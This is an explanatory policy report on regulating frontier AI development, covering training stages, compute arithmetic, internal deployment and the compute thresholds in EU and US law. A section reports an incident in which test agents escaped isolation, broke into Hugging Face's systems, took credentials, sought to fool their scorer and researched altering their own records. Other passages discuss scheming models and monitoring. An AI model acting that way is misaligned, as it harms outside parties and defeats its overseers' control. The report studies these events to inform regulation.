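# Regulating the Development of Frontier AI Models: Scope, Compute Thresholds, and Effects on Innovation and Security

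## What does it take to build a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks for many kinds of users. Early AI laws mostly dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or credit decisions. The European Union and several US states have now also enacted laws on how companies develop, test and secure the models themselves, though the US Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Duties under these laws begin at particular points in a model's development, and many depend on how much computation the developer used to train it.

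Building a frontier AI model requires compute, data, talent and capital. Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, along with the buildings and electricity needed to run them. Data are the text, code, images and records of completed tasks that the model learns from. Talent means the researchers and engineers who can design a training run at this scale and fix problems when they arise. Capital pays for the other three, mostly before the model brings in any revenue.

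### Weights, tokens and operations

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Training adjusts these numbers. The finished set, called the model's weights, is an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of how regulators measure AI models, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish the model (the weights and source code) from the system, which includes everything around the model, such as the interface customers use and its calls to other software.

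The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that all the chips perform over the whole training run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

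### One model from chips to customers

A company that wants to build a new model first needs chips, which it can buy or rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. A one-gigawatt data centre, which needs roughly as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about two years to build by Epoch AI's estimate in *Trends in AI* (2026), so someone has to commit to the site well before anyone knows which model will run there.

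Once developers have the chips, their researchers first train many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and training settings for the main run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls such experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

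The developer then pre-trains the model by breaking a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and having the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the largest models today use tens of trillions, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. Frontier training runs last for months. Epoch AI found that their length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It argued that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expected developers to reach that limit around 2027.

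Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The scores come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as running a program the model has written. Developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), nevertheless describes post-training methods as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that pre-training has already produced.

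How much each phase contributes has changed over time. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Since early 2026, however, log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI's test set is small and comes from its own code.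 Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

Testing runs alongside this work and intensifies before release. Staff and outside evaluators measure the model's capabilities, including how much it could help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and "red teams" try to provoke harmful or unintended behavior. Because testing only the base model would miss much of what customers eventually receive, Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators first apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to draw out the model's full capabilities.

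A company can use a model internally well before the public sees it. Internal uses include automating research and monitoring other systems (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A developer may also use a model to write synthetic data for training another. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (models that write and run software with little supervision), valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

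Developers release models in two main ways. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer watch for misuse, add filters, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall those copies, and users can remove the restraints added in post-training.

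Models keep changing after release. Developers issue updated versions, often from the same base model. Other companies fine-tune a model for their own purposes or add software that lets the model search, use tools and work through long tasks. Developers can also create a new model through distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so even a closed model can be distilled.

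The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. It continues for as long as the model is in service and competes with research for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, while serving around a billion users. Much of the future demand may come from agents. An Epoch report summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

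### Estimating the size of a training run

A simple formula gives the compute of a pre-training run before it starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many current models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only their active parameters.

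Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the threshold of 10^25 in EU law and below the 10^26 in several US state laws.

The time needed to train a model depends on how fast its chips run in practice. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for such estimates, can in theory perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or for other chips. A reasonable estimate of the effective speed is 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, 3.6 × 10^25 operations would take 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours. A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish in 1,000 hours, about six weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $50 million.

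The dollar figure is much less certain than the operation count. Heim and Koessler give about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which scales to roughly $25 million for this example, half the sum above. They assume a slightly lower price, $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, but most of the gap comes from the higher chip speed their figures imply, an effective 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Neither assumption is unreasonable, and a developer's real rate depends on its engineering and the discounts it can negotiate.

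Both sums also cover only a single successful pre-training run. They leave out earlier experiments, failed or restarted runs, staff salaries, and post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could treat post-training as minor because fine-tuning typically used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Developers have since put far more reinforcement learning into their reasoning models, so the formula probably omits a larger share of the compute now.

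Inference compute can be estimated in the same way. Running a model requires only the two operations per active parameter, so the example model uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. Inference would match the model's entire pre-training compute after 45 trillion tokens, which a billion users at 1,000 tokens a day each would reach in 45 days.

### Known figures and leading developers

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from hardware, timing and scattered disclosures. The usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning, using Epoch AI's database, give 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra of the same year and 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024. According to Epoch AI, the first model in that database above 10^26 was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI,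 in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in late September 2026.

Some newer models may have used more compute than Grok 4, but no independent estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The short analyses that Epoch AI published between mid-September and mid-November did not include one. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a fivefold increase from Grok 4 would give roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. But the trend is a poor guide to any single model. GPT-5 came out a few weeks after Grok 4 and was smaller, and Transformer reports that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better.

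Most of the leading developers are American. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London but owned by Google), Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its median estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from the equivalent of about 0.6 million H100 chips at SpaceXAI to 1.6 million at Google DeepMind and 1.7 million at OpenAI, with the top two too close to rank with confidence. Microsoft has joined the leading developers more recently. It reported that its MAI-2 base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's log-perplexity test, and thezvi relays that this is close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic led in overall capability in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

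China's main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and many of them publish their models' weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities in October 2026. These companies have much less hardware in their own country than American developers do. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models is Mistral AI, in Paris, which has released many of its models with open weights.

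## At which stages of development can a rule take hold?

A government can regulate a model at any of seven stages: the purchase of chips and construction of data centres, the start of a large training run, post-training, internal use, release, modification by others, and inference. In the early stages, a regulator can see the hardware but knows little about what the model will be able to do. By release, the developer knows much more, and outsiders can check some of it. But by then someone may have stolen the weights, or the model may have caused harm during a test.

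### Chips, data centres and the start of training

Large data centres are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies worldwide. Chip makers know who bought their hardware, and cloud providers know who rents it. A regulator can therefore ask for reports of large clusters and, later, for anonymised reports of how much their owners use them. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, without learning anything about the computation itself. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

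That protects trade secrets, but it also limits what rules on hardware can achieve. A government that restricted construction on safety grounds would be guessing about models that nobody has designed. But if it kept no record of large clusters, it could not tell whether a company had started a large training run without reporting it. Belfield accepts that the approach depends on frontier training staying large and concentrated. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. Chip export controls also apply at this stage, though they serve a different purpose.

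When a training run is about to start, the developer has the most useful information because it knows the run's planned size, data and design. The simplest rule would require the developer to notify the government. Under Belfield's proposal, this could grow into a requirement to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities, security and testing plans. Regulators might eventually approve runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because developers already plan these runs carefully and, at the time of writing, only a few companies could attempt one, once or twice a year.

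A rule that requires approval before a training run starts depends on predicting what the model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential white paper by 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. It observes that a model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with scale, while particular skills can appear suddenly, though it acknowledges that other researchers dispute the second point. If skills do appear suddenly, the approving official has to rely on a forecast that even the developer cannot make with confidence. Notice and security duties avoid this problem because they do not require anyone to predict how the model will turn out.

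### Post-training and internal use

During post-training, the developer can test the model, but outsiders can see almost nothing of it. The evidence consists of training logs, test scores and records of what the model did in each attempt at a task. In reinforcement learning, the model may already be running software and using tools, so its actions can have consequences before training ends. A rule at this stage could require secure storage of the weights, isolated computers for training tasks, monitoring of the model's actions, and tests at set intervals.

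A test of the base model alone comes too early, and a single test at the end would miss anything that went wrong earlier in development. More frequent tests would catch more problems, but the developer would also have to test models that it later abandons.

The next stage is internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This stage can be long. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced cyber capabilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

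Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal deployment needs separate attention. Companies sometimes give their staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. When a public product misbehaves, customers complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it, but regulators have to rely on the developer's disclosures to learn about an internal model.

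The obvious remedy is a duty to disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report their internal models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safety measures and who oversees them. Some of this could be published and the rest reported confidentially to government. But periodic reports suit products with versions and release dates better than they suit internal models. Staff can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to others, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a description may be out of date within weeks.

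It is also hard to say when internal use begins, since a model that writes code for its own developers is both a research project and a working tool. If a rule is vague about this starting point, developers can decide for themselves when their duties begin. Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act's phrase "put into service" for a company's "own use" as suggesting that the Act covers internal systems, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. California's and New York's laws mention internal use expressly, but Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that both left key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

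### Release, modification and inference

Release is the easiest stage to identify because it has a date, a finished model and usually an announcement. A 2026 bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner, for example, has a section on enabling tests of frontier models before public release. A regulator could go further and withhold permission until the developer has run more tests or added safeguards, as Belfield suggests. The options between blocking a model and releasing it fully include gradual release, restricted access and hosting on the developer's own servers, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which also notes that some rules call for companies to give their reasons for going ahead.

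For open-weight models, a check after release comes too late, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Even restricted sharing can fail. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and that users had posted them on several websites within a week. But a check before release can miss abilities and faults that users find long after launch. For instance, users discovered that a model solves problems better when told to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when important new information appeared.

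Modification by others is harder to track. A developer can see when a company fine-tunes its closed model through the developer's own service, but if the company downloads open weights and works on its own computers, perhaps nobody else knows. Fine-tuning can also be very cheap: Anderljung and colleagues cite Stanford researchers who spent less than $600 in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. A duty on everyone who modifies a model would apply to large numbers of small companies and hobbyists, many of whom change nothing that matters for safety. The original developer is much easier to regulate, but cannot foresee everything that others will do with its model.

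At inference, the cloud provider or the developer holds the records, so a rule could require them to watch for dangerous use, check who their customers are, and cut off accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI use at this stage and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial service. Being available does not mean a mechanism would withstand an adversary, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A cloud provider also cannot monitor or cut off a model that someone runs on their own hardware. Monitoring inference raises a greater privacy problem than monitoring training, because it can reveal what millions of people ask rather than what one company is doing.

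Inference still matters for safety because a model can become more capable when it uses more computation to produce an answer. Ansari gives an example, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, of a skill that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass but might take only 10^24 in a model that tries many times or reasons at length. If the effect is anywhere near that large, a rule based only on training would miss some capable systems.

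### The case for waiting until release

Most of the harm people fear from frontier models can happen only if someone outside the company uses them. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack cannot get it from a model on a private server. While the model stays there, the developer can retrain, restrict or delete it with little effect on anyone else. A rule that applies at release lets regulators focus on the models the public will use.

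Rules that apply earlier in development also cost more per released model. Much of a developer's research compute goes to experiments, many of which fail. If every substantial experiment needed a risk assessment or permission, companies would spend time and money on documents about models that nobody will use, and regulators would have to read them. Limiting the duties to very large runs reduces this burden, which is partly why Belfield favours a compute threshold.

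Release-stage rules also give officials a specific model to test, so they can argue about results instead of forecasts. But the overall argument for these rules assumes that the weights stay with the developer until release and that the model's actions stay inside the company's own systems.

### The case for acting earlier

Anderljung and colleagues questioned the first assumption in 2023. They argued for regulation because dangerous skills can emerge unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models can spread quickly to people whom no regulator controls. They concluded that rules should apply during development, at deployment and afterwards. Much of their evidence concerned models already available to the public, but they pointed out that "theft is feasible before deployment". A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, regardless of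 the rules on release.

Theft of model weights was a real danger. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders. Only a security duty that begins before release addresses this danger. The duty should arguably begin once the weights would be worth stealing, which may be partway through training. The risk of theft is a much weaker reason to require government approval of the training run itself, since a permit does not make a well-guarded model any safer from thieves.

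Stix and colleagues extended the argument to what a model might do inside the company. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so developers have a strong reason to hand researchers' work to the newest model and give it access to code and computing power. If that model is "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend, it would be working on the systems that produce its successors, and perhaps on the research meant to make them safe. The developer could lose control without having released anything. Stix and colleagues also feared a political problem, in which one company's internal models accelerate its research so much that it gains great power unnoticed. Such a company might prefer to keep its best models to itself, and release-stage rules would then apply to fewer and fewer of the most capable models.

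These were scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little information about internal deployment was public. Their better evidence for early rules came from other industries, where governments already regulate dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides during research, before anyone sells a product. The comparison shows that early regulation is feasible, though researchers handling a pathogen know more about the hazard than developers do about a partly trained model. Their own recommendations were for companies and included testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which staff may use the model, setting up an internal oversight board, and sharing key information with government.

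By early 2026 there was already evidence for one part of the scenario, that developers use their models to build successors. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". The quote is not evidence that any of those models schemed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure their hacking skills. The agents gained access to the internet, parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and Hugging Face's servers,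 where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The trouble began during training. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May, more than six weeks before the main intrusion on 11 July. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

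METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, confirmed that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR's researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and had access to over a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it set the scope, which excluded the events during training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. The account of the missed warnings is therefore largely OpenAI's own.

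The incident shows that a model can endanger the public before its release. A model that no outsider could use broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a rule triggered by release would never have applied to it. OpenAI ran the tests partly to decide which safeguards its models would need at deployment. A release-stage rule that requires tests of dangerous skills may therefore lead companies to run more such tests, and the law would need to specify how companies must contain them.

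Early rules requiring a register of data centres or notice of training runs would not have helped, because the government already knew that OpenAI was training models. A useful rule would have covered reinforcement learning and internal testing, where somebody needed to monitor the agents and have the authority to stop them. OpenAI had monitoring for many of its training runs but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI tuned some of its monitoring to the incident while investigating it.

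A duty to report incidents might have achieved less than it seems. People at OpenAI had the early evidence, but neither they nor those who could act on it put it together, so a government office would probably still have been waiting for a report. OpenAI has since begun requiring monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could impose similar duties, but they would burden developers. OpenAI says its wider response brought significant costs and delays to its research, as supporters of release-stage rules would expect.

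The incident supports some of Stix and colleagues' points more than others. An unreleased model with reduced safeguards harmed an outside company, and the public learned of it only afterwards. Some agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own work, but they were apparently trying to pass a test, and METR's findings do not show a lasting hidden goal or an attempt to influence the training of a successor. OpenAI's account does not mention theft of the weights, the pre-release danger that Anderljung and colleagues had singled out.

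### Why the AI Kill Switch Act might have missed it

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the case so poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee and raised the question of whether it would cover an incident like this one.

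The first obstacle is the definition of a covered company, which must offer the technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI had not offered its internal model to anyone. The government could reply that OpenAI qualifies through its commercial products, and that the bill's separate definition of covered technology requires only that a system was developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. The text is loose enough to support either argument. On the government's reading, an internal model above the $100 million threshold would count, but OpenAI has said only that its model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

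The second, more serious obstacle is that an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the agents were still working on their test when they entered Hugging Face's servers. The earlier events in May fit the definition better because they happened in training. Even so, the duty to report would have started only when OpenAI became aware that it had a covered incident. The department could not easily fix the definition of an incident later, because the bill lets it revise only the definitions of a covered company and covered technology.

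Exempting tests makes sense because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a law that treated every success as an incident would overwhelm the government with reports and discourage difficult tests. Other bills draw the exemption more narrowly. *The Frontier Act* (2026), also before the House, exempts a model's deception of its developer when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but has no such exemption for loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights. One trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* covers models that try to transfer weights "outside of a testing environment". Because that wording depends on where the conduct happens, it would suit a breakout better than an exemption for everything that begins as a test. However, this trigger is limited to weights and would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

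## How is a training-compute threshold drawn and counted?

A rule that applies from the start of training needs a test that developers can use before the model exists. Training compute provides one, and several governments have used it to define the models they want to regulate. Their thresholds differ widely, and not all of them count the same operations.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
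|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; 10^20 FLOP/s for computing clusters | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that the model is general-purpose |
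| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The model is a frontier model |
| Frontier Act (federal bill) | 10^26 operations | The model would be a frontier model |

### Where the numbers come from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

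*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the same institute, explains that these numbers were placeholders, to be used until the Department of Commerce wrote more precise technical conditions. The order's main definition described models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

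The order did not explain why it chose 10^26. The figure was about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Grok-3, the first model known to have exceeded the threshold, came out a month after the order was revoked. The order did not explain the lower biological threshold either, but models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than language models, and a single threshold of 10^26 would probably have exempted them all. The cluster threshold is fairly consistent with the main one, since about 100,000 H100 chips have a combined top speed of 10^20 FLOP/s and would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% of that speed.

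The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American one. Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 has them. In 2023, a threshold of 10^25 narrowly covered GPT-4, while one of 10^26 would have covered no known model. That may be why the EU chose the lower number, though the Act does not explain the choice. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users, whereas under Biden's placeholder definition compute alone determined whether a model was covered.

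The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require new legislation by Parliament. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to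 the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The EU's reasons for its other threshold, 10^23 FLOP, are much better documented. The Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) convert this into compute. The Commission estimated that eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By the earlier formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

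Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that an earlier draft set this threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The category is still large. Shortly before the rules took effect in August 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models at the higher threshold and another 126 that might reach it. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even at 10^24, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities falls inside.

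California's legislature first tried a compute threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version replaced the performance test with a requirement that training had cost more than $100 million. The performance test would have covered more models over time as training methods improved, whereas the cost requirement would have exempted more models above 10^26 operations as computing got cheaper.

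California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has neither of these additions. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. Some duties also depend on the developer's revenue. The number is not explained in the definition, but the legislature probably borrowed it from Biden's order, which used the same phrase. The federal Frontier Act bill uses the same figure.

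### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that need oversight, mainly because it correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can be more useful to an attacker, and more people are likely to rely on it, so its failures harm more people.

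Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is not the best indicator of danger. Tests of a model's capabilities would be better, but they can't be run until the model exists. The number of users would also be informative, but nobody knows it before release. A developer can estimate compute with little effort before training starts. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because doing so generally produces a weaker model. Better algorithms weaken this argument over time, but Heim and Koessler expected the change to be gradual.

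A compute threshold also exempts small developers. At the two prices used in the earlier cost example, a pre-training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million to $140 million, far more than a university department or an ordinary start-up could afford. A run of 10^25 would cost a tenth of that, so the lower European threshold can affect companies that California's would exempt.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be an "initial filter" that alerts regulators to a model and requires its developer to investigate the risks. The results of that investigation, especially the capability tests, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A law could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

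This makes the crudeness of the measure easier to accept. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, which is much less burdensome than a ban. Heim and Koessler found that both Biden's order and the EU Act mostly used their thresholds this way.

### Which operations count

There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when the Institute for Law & AI published *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Most estimates covered only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only that run too, because scaling laws describe the effects of pre-training compute, fine-tuning added little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that repeated measurements would be impractical.

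For reasoning models, fine-tuning no longer takes only a small share of training compute. Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, a count that leaves them out could miss a large part of what makes a model capable.

California counts them. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

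8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The model is above California's threshold. If only pre-training counted, it would be below.

The company might become a frontier developer well before the total reached 10^26. California's definition covers anyone who has begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A company that planned both phases from the start would qualify when pre-training began. If it decided on the extra reinforcement learning later, it would apparently qualify only when it made that decision. An outsider would find it hard to prove what the company had intended.

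The same phrase seems to exempt companies that make small changes to other people's models. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has not itself used that much compute. The definition does not mention synthetic data or failed runs, so California developers must decide for themselves whether to count them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers applying the 10^23 test count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, they count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If they merge the weights of several models, they include the compute used to train each one.

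Synthetic data can make a large difference. If the data are not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate them, including any samples it threw away. Suppose a company pre-trains a small model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on text from a larger model with 400 billion active parameters. Generating 10 trillion tokens with the larger model takes two operations per parameter for each token:

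2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

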